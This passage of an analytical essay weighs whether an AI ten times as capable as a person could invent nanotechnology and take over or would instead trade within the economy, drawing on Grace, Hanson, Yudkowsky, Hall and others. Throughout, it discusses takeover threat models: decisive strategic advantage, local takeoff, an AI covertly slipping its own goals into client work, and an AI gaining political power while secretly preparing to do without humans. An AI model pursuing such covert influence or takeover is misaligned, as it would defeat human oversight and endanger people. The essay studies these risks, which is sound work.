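# Could an AI ten times as capable as a person quickly invent nanotechnology and take over, or would it join the economy as one more participant?

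## What the question means

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what an AI could do if it were clearly, but not immeasurably, more capable than a person. Suppose a laboratory builds an AI as capable as ten skilled people. Some expect it to work out within days or weeks how to make molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things by placing molecules where they are wanted), get some made, and overpower everyone else before anyone can respond. Others expect it to become one very productive member of society. It would do the work of a good research group, its owners would sell that work, other people and AIs would use the results, and technology would advance a little faster.

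*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) describes both possibilities in a list of gaps in the usual argument that superhuman AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk") to humanity. In the first, a rapid takeover might be possible without vastly superhuman AI, if minds only slightly more capable than ours could come up with highly destructive ideas. In the second, each AI contributes more to technology than the best human geniuses do, but not more than society as a whole, and the proceeds go to its human owners.

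Much of the disagreement depends on what "ten times human" means, and the phrase has at least three meanings that come apart quickly.

### Faster, more or better

Most of this vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, explains the ambiguity with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. A mind can improve in roughly the same ways.

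"Ten times as capable" could mean that the AI thinks like a capable person but ten times as fast. Running around the clock, it would do 1,680 hours of thinking in a week, or about 42 ordinary working weeks. If it designed nanotechnology in a week, it would have spent most of one person's working year on the design.

That is much less exotic than the usual examples. J. Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, imagined a human-level AI running a thousand times as fast as a person. It could read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a person's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a more extreme example from Bostrom. To a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to fall, and at a million times human speed a mind could do a millennium of intellectual work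 in one working day. At ten times human speed, the teacup would seem to take a few seconds to fall, so intuitions about a nearly frozen outside world don't apply.

On the collective reading, the AI does ten people's work at once. It might be ten instances (running copies of the same model) or one system that attends to ten jobs. *Superintelligence 5* illustrates how this differs from one person working at ten times the speed, using the task of finding a fact on the internet. Someone ten times as fast would find it about ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one of them alone, unless they found a clever way to divide the search. A group generally gains only where the work splits into parts, loses time to communication, and finishes no single part faster than one member would. Its members do have the advantage of knowing different things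 and trying different approaches, but ten copies of one model would presumably have less of that advantage than ten people.

On the quality reading, the AI has better ideas than any person. The gap would be like the one between people and other animals, or between people with and without some particular mental capacity. Hall's examples are da Vinci, Newton and Einstein, who are generally thought to have seen things that ordinary people couldn't have seen however long they took. He asks whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would simply get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself in an exponential takeoff. He leaves the question open, but speed and quality need separate treatment because, if the answer is yes, no amount of extra speed makes up for a missing kind of insight.

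"Ten times as intelligent" has no exact meaning, because no scale measures intelligence in multiples. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so someone with an IQ of 200 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100. *Superintelligence 5* concedes that it isn't obvious how to multiply the quality of a mind by a given factor, partly because quality can improve in several different ways. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence has many dimensions, and that one mind may be extreme in some and ordinary in others. In *Human ≠ AGI* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), Roman Yampolskiy (2020) writes that an agent that combined the abilities separate AI programs already had in 2020 would on average outperform any single person across all possible problems, though perhaps not humanity taken as one agent. An AI can therefore be far more capable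 than any individual but less capable than humanity as a whole.

Even "human-level" is ambiguous. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, from the same series on Bostrom's book, distinguishes a machine that does a task as well as a person at any price from one that does it as well at a person's price. An AI that matches ten researchers but costs as much as a thousand would have little practical use. If it costs as much as one, its owner will want many more of them, and the question becomes one about many AIs instead of a single one.

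The practical way to define "ten times as capable" is to count work. One human-equivalent is the mental work one capable person does in a given time, so a 10x human-equivalent AI does the work of about ten capable people, whether because it is faster, does more at once or thinks better. This measure covers how much the AI gets done on ordinary tasks, but not how it would do on tasks where ten people, or ten thousand, would all fail.

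An argument can therefore hold on one reading and fail on another. One example is the claim that a 10x human-equivalent AI would soon solve a problem that has defeated a thousand specialists for years. On the collective reading the claim is weak, since the AI amounts to ten more specialists. On the speed reading it might be true if the solution needs one long train of thought in a single mind, and none of the thousand had time for it. On the quality reading it could easily be true, provided the obstacle was an idea that none of the thousand was able to have. Someone who defends the claim on the quality reading and someone who attacks it on the collective reading do not yet disagree, because they are discussing different claims.

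### Superintelligence, takeover and takeoff

Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence correspond to the three readings, but at a much higher level. *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in the wiki of the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, briefly defines the first form as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. The wiki's *Quality superintelligence* defines the second as a system that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. On Bostrom's definition, which the EA Forum also records, its overall performance across many very general domains must vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system. Companies and scientific fields are cognitive systems in this sense, so ten human-equivalents working together would not qualify, because they are only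 a small team.

The forms differ in what Bostrom calls direct reach, the tasks that each is good at straight away. But any of them could in time build the others, so their indirect reach is the same. He also gives reasons to think that machines could become well over ten times as capable as a person. Electronic components run some ten million times faster than neurons, and software is easy to copy and edit. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that his book uses three quite different conceptions of intelligence.

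In the first picture, the winner obtains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what counts as such an advantage depends on the holder's situation. A technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because the winner perhaps has to be safe from every existing and future attack.

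The discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) centers on a rough estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, remarked that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant thought the requirement too strong, since a project could target the armies and ignore the rest of the economy, or could steal faster than the economy grows. Either way, an AI equivalent to ten extra workers would barely change what a billion-dollar project produces. Anyone who expects such an AI to take over needs some further step that turns a small lead into an enormous one.

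One possible meaning is a local takeoff, often called "foom", in which one AI project quickly goes from a tiny share of the world's capability to more than the rest combined. The economist Robin Hanson, who doubts that this will happen, described it in *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Luke Muehlhauser reprints in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016). In this scenario, a small team with one AI system finds a big innovation in the system's design. The innovation lets the team and the AI quickly find several more, until the AI is better than the rest of the world put together at stealing resources or making itself smarter. The AI then outgrows the whole world economy, all within days to months.

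A takeoff can be fast without being local, if AI improves very quickly across many companies and countries at once and nobody gets far ahead. Bostrom thinks a fast or medium-speed takeoff is likely. *Superintelligence 6*, another post from the reading group, reconstructs his argument step by step, but its writer doesn't think the argument holds.

The other candidate is a single invention. The standard example is molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things by placing molecules where they are wanted, and that could copy themselves. Nobody has built such machines. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. J. Storrs “Josh” Hall* distinguishes this "real" nanotechnology from the films and powders that later took over the name. Without it, an AI at odds with humanity would still need people to make its chips, generate its electricity and repair its robots, and people could stop. Machines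 that could build whatever it needed, including more of themselves, would end that dependence. According to the Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI*, K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, the 1986 book that made the idea famous, already predicted that automated design systems would create nanosystems well beyond what human designers could manage.

### Where the dispute comes from

The argument took its present shape in late 2008, when Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Their posts make up much of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to make better tools until it can "take over the world". He asked why anyone who found that plan unreasonable should fear the same from a small team of AI minds, or from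 a single one. They also argued about nanotechnology: Yudkowsky titled one of his posts "Total Nano Domination", and Hanson followed it with "Dreams of Autarky" (autarky means self-sufficiency). In a 2007 paper, Hall had concluded that unlimited self-improvement would need a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists. In February 2009 the Foresight Institute published his argument, in *Singularity, part 3*, that an AI does better by trading than by improving itself alone. Yudkowsky replied below the post that he and Hanson had already discussed this at great length. In August 2022 Grace restated the case for an AI that takes part in the economy, with more weight on how human societies accumulate knowledge.

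Three views have come out of these exchanges. Hall, Hanson and Grace hold versions of the one-node view, that a moderately superhuman AI would join human civilization as one participant and not outmatch it. Hanson argues mainly against the local takeoff, and Grace allows that AI systems might take power in the long run as they become more capable. In a 2016 comment under Muehlhauser's post, Hall said Hanson's conclusion was likely right but objected to his argument for it.

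Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of the integrated-mind view, which holds that a unified mind above human level can do things that no number of humans can do together. People who hold this view have in mind what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence, though they expect the effect to begin well below godlike ability.

The many-copies view is that the danger comes from the number of AI copies that can run at once, not from one exceptional AI. In a passage quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who represents this view, writes of a "vast population of superhuman AI agents" that would likely reach technologies such as molecular nanotechnology a year or two into the process. Hanson also describes billions of machine minds in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, but in his account they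 work in the economy.

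## The case that it would join society as one participant

No single author sets out the one-node view step by step, but its defenders' arguments fit together like this:

1. Great technical feats are the work of large communities that draw on inherited knowledge.
2. Humanity as a whole has not built molecular nanotechnology.
3. An AI worth ten people adds little to humanity as a whole.
4. So the AI would not build molecular nanotechnology quickly.
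5. So its best route to influence is to trade with everyone else.

Grace argues for most of this, though she writes about new weapons rather than nanotechnology. *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from Magnus Vinding's 2016 book *Reflections on Intelligence*, supports the claim about communities. Hanson gives the most detailed reasons to doubt that one AI project could race ahead, and Hall gives the economic case for trade. Nobody disputes that humanity lacks molecular nanotechnology, but people draw different conclusions from this.

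### Inherited knowledge

Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture, electronics and information. Intelligence produced most of what Bob enjoys, but it was mainly that of the people who lived between Alice's time and his, who shared and accumulated their discoveries. Bob also benefits from much better coordination, through banks, instant messaging and the internet, whereas Alice might occasionally see several tribes meet to trade.

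This argument relies on cumulative culture, the knowledge, tools and institutions that people pass on and add to over generations. Grace names *The Secrets of Our Success*, by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, as the standard reference. She says she hasn't read the book and doesn't know how controversial the idea is, but she doesn't see how it could be false.

Intelligence might still give a huge advantage among people who share the same inheritance. Grace doubts this too, because today's geniuses live much like everyone else. This seems to me the weakest step in the argument, because how well people live is a poor guide to what they could invent.

 

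So matching one person's intelligence would not, by itself, let an AI do much. A human-level AI cut off from society would be in Alice's position, and Grace describes the result as "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

Vinding reaches a similar conclusion from the meaning of the word "intelligence". Kaj Sotala summarizes the argument in *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (2017) before responding to it. When people talk about intelligence, they mostly mean the ability to achieve goals, and that ability depends on tools. These include tools in the brain and body, physical devices, ideas and ways of thinking learned from other people, and the specialized economy that produces things no one could make alone, such as laptops and pencils. On this account, a person differs from a chimpanzee mainly in being able to become "a well-connected neuron in the collective human brain".

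Vinding cites the software engineer Ramez Naam, who wrote in 2010 that some organizations are already superhuman intelligences. Intel's engineers use computers to design chips, which go into faster computers that do more of the design work. Intel can therefore improve itself and do things no individual could, yet Naam observed that its growth had slowed as it got larger. Vinding adds that even a company of that size is a tiny part of the world economy and depends entirely on the rest of it. An AI ten times as capable as a person would be a much smaller part.

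One objection is that an AI would not start where Alice did, because it could read most of what humanity has written and so begin with a large share of the inheritance. Grace concedes this. Her best guess is that AIs will easily do better than people at extracting information from humanity's stock and at coordinating with each other. If so, she writes, AIs may be even better placed to compete with humans than the usual argument implies, and the mistake she is correcting might make little difference to the outcome.

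That is a big concession, but it mostly concerns catching up. Reading could bring an AI to the limit of what people know in every field at once, which no person manages. The AI would still have only ten people's worth of effort to put into going further.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

An AI that learns by reading also misses whatever people never wrote down. Vinding, in a passage Sotala quotes, argues that most of what people do in the economy relies on such tacit knowledge. His examples include turning the right knobs and handles on an oil rig and reading people's faces. He thinks people can learn most of it only through repeated trial and error, so any system that wants to expand the economy has to work with the people and organizations that already have it. Grace adds that some information is contained in objects. A factory's owner benefits from the thinking of the people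 who built it, even if the owner couldn't explain that thinking and nobody has put it on the internet.

An AI developing nanotechnology would run into this problem early. It would need someone to make the first parts, and laboratory work depends heavily on skills that technicians learn by doing.

Sotala finds Vinding's argument compelling but thinks that progress in AI has weakened it. He argues that tacit knowledge is essentially pattern recognition, which machines were quickly getting good at. By the time he wrote, computers already outperformed people at recognizing faces and were starting to match them at reading emotional expressions. An AI system from DeepMind had improved the power efficiency of Google's data centers by 15 percent, even though engineers had already optimized them heavily.

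Learning like this took a lot of data. Sotala cites a rule of thumb that a deep learning system needed at least 10 million labeled examples to match or beat human performance. But he expected businesses to collect the data, because each success would justify buying more sensors. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had already said that the company might ask Google to install more of them. Businesses may also reorganize around the AI, making the old know-how obsolete so that no machine has to learn it. Sotala's example is Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm arranges the goods in an order that makes little intuitive sense to people.

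The data-center example favors Sotala because a data center already exists, produces records in bulk, and has a clear measure of success. Nobody has records of running a molecular factory, so an AI would have to generate that experience by trying things. Sotala's mechanism also needs time. He imagined several decades of sensors and automation before an AI arrived that could do everything a person can. If such an AI came sooner, more of the know-how would still be in people's heads. And an AI that picks up know-how by working inside companies is participating in the economy while it learns, much as the one-node view predicts.

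### What ten more people would add

Grace's central argument would apply even to an AI that had read everything and learned every trade. A person's labor buys a small piece of what society can produce. Someone twice as smart as any other human would get a larger piece, but not technology that is twice as good, because everyone buys from the same stock. Each person adds so little to that stock that doubling one person's contribution would barely change it.

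So she thinks that people who expect a somewhat superhuman AI to have somewhat superhuman technology are confusing what a person does with what a society does. A society occasionally produces an extraordinary weapon, but only by having something like a hundred thousand people work on it for years. She writes that expecting better weapons from an entity somewhat smarter than one person is "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

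Her example is the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, which she says took a hundred thousand people several years. The following illustrative arithmetic is not hers. If "several years" means three, the project took 300,000 person-years. The arithmetic also assumes that the work divides perfectly and that newcomers are useful at once, both of which favor the AI. An AI equivalent to ten people would need 30,000 years to do the work alone. If it joined the 100,000 workers instead, the project would finish a little under three hours sooner.

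The result looks very different for a field of twenty people. If they could finish their job in three years, the job takes 60 person-years of work. The AI could do it alone in six years, or join them and finish in two.

| Size of the job | People already on it | Time without the AI | Time for the AI alone | Time if the AI joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 person-years | 100,000 | 3 years | 30,000 years | 3 years, less about 2.6 hours |
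| 60 person-years | 20 | 3 years | 6 years | 2 years |
| 300,000 person-years | 20 | 15,000 years | 30,000 years | 10,000 years |

Grace writes that how far an AI could get ahead of humanity depends on how few people are working on the problem and how much their progress depends on the most capable of them. But even in a small field, the AI can finish quickly only if the job itself is small. In the last row of the table, the AI makes twenty people 1.5 times as fast, and they still won't finish a job as big as the Manhattan Project in any time that matters.

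An AI equal to ten people would do ten person-months of work in a month. One that ran around the clock at ten times human speed would do a little over three person-years. So if such an AI could design molecular nanotechnology within a month purely by doing more work or working faster, one able person could finish the design in a few years, starting from what people already know.

That isn't absurd, but it raises the question of why nobody has done it. Perhaps hardly anyone has tried. Most of what is now called nanotechnology is films and powders, so few people may have seriously worked on self-copying molecular machines. In that case, humanity's failure to build them is weak evidence that they are hard to build. The size of the economy is also little help in judging the difficulty. Epoch AI lists whether AIs could develop molecular nanotechnology among the questions that are hard to answer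 from economic output, even if AI raised that output a hundredfold. Defenders of the one-node view would answer that few people have tried because the job is large and depends on tools that nobody has made yet, which would put it closer to the last row of the table.

Most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and ran plants, so the headcount greatly overstates how much thinking the project took. An AI worth ten scientists would have made more difference to the physics than the table indicates, but it would not have built or run the plants.

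The other problem comes from Grace's own account. John von Neumann, whom she calls "a mythically smart scientist", joined the project, and it still took years. But she finds it plausible that without a few specific people it would have taken twice as many person-years, and she suspects that they were mostly the ones running things. On the illustrative numbers, such a group saved 300,000 person-years, far more than its members worked themselves. An AI in such a position might also contribute far more than ten ordinary workers, but it would need a hundred thousand people to follow its directions, so it would have to gain this influence from inside society.

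The argument so far compares amounts of work, so it has little bearing on an AI whose advantage is having better ideas. Grace covers that possibility in a footnote. Suppose several people can solve math problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Human society can't solve a 10 either, so the first AI that can will surpass all of humanity at that task, though it is only slightly better than the best person. She treats this as an exception, but her argument fails for nanotechnology if all that is missing is a single idea just beyond what any person can come up with.

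### Many small improvements

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson says that most innovation consists of many small advances, with a few bigger ones now and then. As evidence, he says that the few most-cited papers in every academic field account for a relatively small fraction of all citations. He also points to the best locomotive in service at each date since about 1800, whose speed and energy efficiency rose fairly smoothly. He adds that a big insight usually needs many small complementary ones before it works.

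Neither kind of evidence fits nanotechnology very well. Citations measure how much attention researchers pay to a paper, which may differ a lot from how much it made possible. The locomotive record starts after locomotives were invented, so it shows how an existing technology improves rather than how a new one appears. Hanson's remark about complementary insights is more relevant. If it holds here, an AI that had the key idea for a molecular machine would still face a long list of smaller problems, many of which would only come up when someone tried to build it.

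He also argued from the smoothness of past progress that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That estimate looks very long given the progress since 2019. Progress in small steps can still be fast if the steps come quickly.

Hanson's best historical case, from the 2008 posts he and Yudkowsky later collected, is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart came closer than anyone else Hanson knows of to the UberTool plan of using better tools to make better tools. In 1962 he proposed using computers to create rapidly improving tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. He understood earlier than almost anyone what computers, the most powerful invention of the century, could do, and he had a skilled team working on them for years. But the team did not become radically productive, even at improving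 its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

Hanson doubts it would have made much difference if Engelbart had traveled forward in time to see a modern demonstration. Most tools need thousands of small insights besides the few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. If molecular nanotechnology is like this, an AI with a correct picture of the finished machine would be roughly where Engelbart was in 1968.

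Yudkowsky drew a different lesson. He thinks human brains took over the world and Engelbart failed to because of how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next round of work, and how much each win helps it to win again. Engelbart's tools sped up some of his team's work but left their brains unchanged. An AI that redesigned its own mind could use each improvement to make the next one much sooner. This is a serious objection to the comparison, but it applies only if the AI can improve itself quickly, not if it stays ten times as capable as a person.

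### Ideas leak

Even if one project found something important, it would have to keep its lead. In the same collection, Hanson lists conditions that make the best competitor more or less dominant. The winner tends to be further ahead when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when earlier wins make later ones easier. Competitors stay closer together when they need inputs from each other, share standards, and can learn about each other's work. He thinks the first living things had very unequal success, since our form of life seems to have eliminated every other. Farming and industry, in his view, produced much less inequality, mainly because information had begun leaking much more easily.

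A nanotechnology project would probably leak the way other projects do. It would involve buying instruments, ordering parts and employing people, some of whom would change jobs or talk. An AI could keep its thoughts secret more easily than a team of engineers could, so most leaks would come from the stage when other people have to make things for it.

In the passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser reprints, Hanson notes that a local takeoff would require the winning team to keep its discoveries secret for long enough. He then gives fifteen reasons to doubt this scenario, including that high-level design had mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research, that better algorithms seemed to follow from better hardware, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. He also denies that intelligence is vastly more productive in research than in other work.

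If Hanson is right about the geniuses, that supports Grace's treatment of the AI as ten more workers. But the passage is almost entirely one-line assertions. A commenter, Romeo Stevens, complained that Hanson's wording is much stronger than the sources he cites. Muehlhauser, who calls Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the local takeoff, agreed.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper published by the research organization Forethought, argues that AI able to substitute for human research labor would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. This is consistent with the one-node view, because the paper is about AI that takes over research labor in general, and ten human-equivalents would replace very little of it. Grace says that the outcome probably depends on how much mental work the AI systems do in total. She writes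 that AIs only slightly more capable than von Neumann in total probably couldn't take over the world, while AIs as capable as a million human civilizations probably could. On the illustrative numbers above, an AI would need to do the work of 3.6 million people to finish a project the size of the Manhattan Project in a month.

Vinding argues that if a million times as many agents suddenly worked on better software, hardware production and energy would soon limit their progress, and that improving those means improving the whole economy. People and machines are already doing that together.

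### Why it would trade

Hall's *Engineering Utopia*, a paper for a workshop of AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence, argues that an AI would do better to concentrate on whatever it is best at and buy the rest. As Sotala summarizes the argument, while the AI works on improving itself, the rest of the economy is also developing better components and better models of thinking.

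An AI that can do the work of ten people might want improvements in ten areas, such as its memory, its vision and its chips. If it does everything itself, each area gets the effort of one person, while thousands of people elsewhere may be working on the same area. The AI can instead put all its effort into one area, sell the results, and use the money to buy what those thousands produce. It can gain from this even if it is better than any human at all ten jobs, for the same reason that a surgeon who types quickly still hires a typist. An AI that refuses to trade falls behind a similar one that trades.

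Hall concluded that an individual AI would be "most effective as a cooperating element of a community", as an individual person is. He did not think this made AI safe, because he also expected whole communities of AIs to outgrow the human race fairly quickly.

Grace reaches a similar conclusion from her account of where human power comes from. If people are powerful mostly because their labor buys access to what society has built, then AIs will usually sell their work too, and the results will add to society's shared stock. She sees no more reason for a moderately superhuman AI to build a private, competing stock of knowledge than for a household to.

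She then argues that trade would make an AI's owners richer and leave the AI with little power of its own, since humans would presumably own it and it would not need wages to do the work it was trained for. The exception would be influence that it sneaks into its work, for example by writing advertisements that satisfy the client and also slightly further its own goals. Its power would also depend on what people let it do. A human's power varies enormously with whether others employ, pay or listen to them, and an AI without legal rights might be at a disadvantage in trade and politics.

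This weakens the conclusion that trade is the AI's best route to influence, because an AI that wants influence but can't keep what it earns would have more reason to look for another route. Grace's point suggests that the AI would have trouble gaining power through the economy, but it does not show that the AI would be content with its place there.

An AI that joined society could also gain far more than an ordinary share of its power. In a comment on Sotala's post, Vadim Kosoy says that power is very unevenly distributed among people, with the average person having far less than a president. He suggests that an AI might join society, use charisma and political skill to become a world leader, and then secretly prepare to do without humans. Doing the ordinary work of ten people would not make it a world leader, but having ten times the political skill of a capable politician might.

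Yudkowsky objects to the trade argument on the grounds that a hostile AI with a decisive lead would gain more by taking over. In a comment on one of Hanson's posts, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he supposes that sharing technology and trading is worth 10 units to such an AI, and taking over the universe is worth 1,000. He expects it to take over, and asks whether Hanson agrees that a hostile AI would do this if it alone had nanotechnology.

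The numbers only illustrate that one payoff is much bigger than the other. With these numbers, if a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, an attempt would be worth more than trading whenever its chance of success was above one percent. Hall's argument compares trading with working alone, so it does not settle what an AI would do if it had a reasonable chance of seizing everything. For that case, the one-node view depends on the earlier claim that no such chance would come up soon.

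Hanson agreed that an AI that saw itself in a total war would fight rather than trade. But he replied that any technology can look like a winner-take-all contest if everyone expects everyone else to treat it as one, and he wanted a very good argument that AI was far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology.

Hanson allowed that such an argument might be built on a distinction Yudkowsky had already drawn between three possibilities, but said he hadn't yet seen anyone do it. In the first, technology advances smoothly enough that nobody dominates, even if competitors keep their discoveries to themselves. In the second, the advance is steep enough for one competitor to pull ahead if competitors don't share their discoveries, but not if they do. In the third, there are cliffs, where a single further discovery gives one competitor the option of taking over, however much they had all shared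 before. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology probably belonged in the second group and that the cliff was in AI itself.

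## The case that a single mind differs in kind

Yudkowsky's main evidence that AI could bring such a sharp jump in ability is that evolution has already produced one. Chimpanzees are our close relatives, with brains about a quarter the size of ours. People have landed on the Moon, but even a billion chimpanzees could not design a rocket, because none of them can learn the mathematics.

People who hold the integrated-mind view think that a mind somewhat above the human level would relate to us much as we relate to chimpanzees. Some number of chimpanzees could gather as much fruit as one person, but no number of them could design a rocket. If they are right, no number of people could match the AI on the hardest tasks, and Grace's comparison of one AI with the hundred thousand people of the Manhattan Project would fail.

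In Bostrom's terms, this is a difference in quality. The chimpanzee comparison is good evidence that such differences exist, but much weaker evidence about how far above human ability the next one lies. An AI ten times as capable as a person might fall well short of it.

### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the most detailed defense of the view. He asks whether a mind that improves its own thinking can use each improvement to make a larger one.

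Yudkowsky compares improvement in AI to a nuclear reactor, where the neutrons from one split atom go on to split others. If each neutron leads on average to less than one new neutron, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to more than one, the reaction grows. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, doubled its output only every two minutes, because its growth depended on a small share of neutrons that came out late. With the same surplus from neutrons released immediately, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Improvement in AI could die out, grow at something like the pace of an economy (roughly the view he attributes to Hanson), or run away. Yudkowsky expects it to run away, and he looks for evidence in what has produced gains before.

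He starts with the difference between chimpanzees and people, which he thinks lies mostly in better algorithms, because evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, yet it took about five million years to get from our ape-like ancestors to us. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking on 19 percent, and extra thinking brought little benefit, brains should have shrunk to save the energy. Over human evolution they grew instead, so better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more useful. Brains grew only about fourfold, which suggests that minds can improve a great deal without exponentially more hardware.

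He acknowledges that this reveals little about how large the returns are. Brains may have stopped growing because babies with bigger heads were harder to deliver. Neanderthals may have had bigger brains than ours, and among living people brain size correlates with IQ at only about 0.3.

Yudkowsky also argues that human ancestors improved at a steady or slightly rising pace under natural selection, a slow process without foresight, so engineers or an AI that redesigns itself should be able to make improvements more easily. Selection on brains probably grew stronger over time, which could have hidden falling returns, but he thinks it could not have hidden much. A mutation that raises an animal's reproductive success by 3 percent has only about a 6 percent chance of spreading through the population, so if each mutation had come to add much less, brains would hardly have evolved any further.

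That is a reasonable argument about evolution. Extending it to an AI that improves itself explosively is conjecture, and the conjecture doesn't apply to an AI that stays ten times as capable as a person.

### Speed and numbers

Yudkowsky's central point about speed is that some things have to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. Intel could have afforded to double its research staff but didn't, presumably because it expected its best future discoveries to build on ones it hadn't made yet. Neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so whatever a person does in one second takes at most about a hundred successive steps. A processor can run through billions, so a computer can carry out much longer chains of reasoning in the same time.

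Yet he doesn't expect speed to be decisive. He writes that sped-up humans "would not constitute superintelligences", and points out that the dominant species on Earth is not the one with the fastest neurons. He also accepts that particle physicists and astronomers mostly wait for their instruments, so astronomers who thought faster would still have to wait for telescope time.

Yudkowsky infers that thinking limits progress in most fields, because most laboratories close overnight so that the researchers can sleep. The inference is shaky, since many experiments run unattended overnight and laboratories also need technicians during the day. He pictures the AI as a whole civilization thinking quickly inside a box with slow internet access, much as in his story "That Alien Message". But he concedes that slow tools could hold back an AI, as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in the Chicago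 reactor.

For an AI worth ten people, the most important step in the argument is whether many people can match one stronger mind. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against a team called The World. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated them with advice from another master. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into anything. Yudkowsky thinks The World played far better than its best members could have alone, so numbers helped. But The World lost even though its voters had thousands of times as many synapses as Kasparov.

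His explanation is that the players could only talk. None of them could study a position closely, copy the resulting state of mind into a hundred teammates, have each explore a different continuation, and then combine what they found. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one game, most of the voters were weak players, and chess rewards a single consistent plan. Yudkowsky later added a footnote saying that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's forum, which weakens it considerably.

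He also thinks science benefits far more from extra decades than from extra scientists. The world has many more scientists than it used to, but he sees no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He says this is his impression of fields he mostly knows from a distance.

If the impression is right, it may be because problems get harder as the easy ones run out, or because discoveries depend on earlier discoveries, so extra scientists have little to do. Yudkowsky admits that in either case an AI spreading onto more hardware would also gain little, because the difficulty lies in the problems. His argument works only if the trouble comes from the way people organize science. He suggests that funders can't tell good work from bad, that established scientists resist new ideas until they retire, and that universities know how to produce PhDs but not scientists. These are plausible,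 but he says this kind of sociology isn't his field.

*Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) cites the same diminishing returns in academic science as a reason to doubt that large collections of AI agents would become superintelligent. Adding researchers has helped science less and less, but we can't tell from that whether one better researcher would avoid the problem.

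### How much thinking civilization does

Yudkowsky then asks how much brainpower an AI would have to match. Seven billion people, each with about 10¹⁶ synaptic operations per second, come to roughly 10²⁶. He thinks this hugely overstates what humanity can apply to a technical problem, because most people are not scientists and most scientists work on something else. Scientists also sleep, spend years learning what others already know, and lose a lot in explaining things to each other.

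He gives no estimate of the total loss, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose one person in a thousand does research, and one researcher in a thousand works on the problem. That leaves 7,000 people. Suppose they work a quarter of the hours in the week, spend half of that time on the problem, and spend nine-tenths of that half duplicating each other's learning and thinking. Their effective brainpower is then about 10¹⁸ operations per second, a hundred-millionth of the original figure.

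An AI with the raw power of ten brains, all applied to the problem, would have 10¹⁷, roughly a tenth of the field's effective total. By headcount, ten researchers among 7,000 are about one seven-hundredth of the field. Human inefficiency could therefore make the AI about eighty times as important to the field as Grace's way of counting suggests, though the AI would still have much less power than the field as a whole.

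To close the rest of the gap, the AI would have to use its brainpower better than people do. Yudkowsky thinks this would be easy, because human brains did not evolve for science. He points to the chess program Deep Rybka 3, which was far stronger than Kasparov while running on 2.8 billion operations per second, less than a millionth of what Yudkowsky estimates for one brain. Pocket calculators beat people at multiplication by a much larger margin. He suspects that scientists, even at their moments of greatest insight, use their brainpower with an efficiency somewhere between these two cases.

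This is the least secure step. Chess and multiplication have exact rules, and people wrote programs for them long before anyone could write a program that did research. Yudkowsky expected that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power for its AI to rival the effective brainpower of civilization. AI companies have since bought computers that perform far more than 10¹⁸ operations per second, and no AI has overshadowed civilization, so hardware alone is not enough without better algorithms.

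### What one mind could do that a group can't

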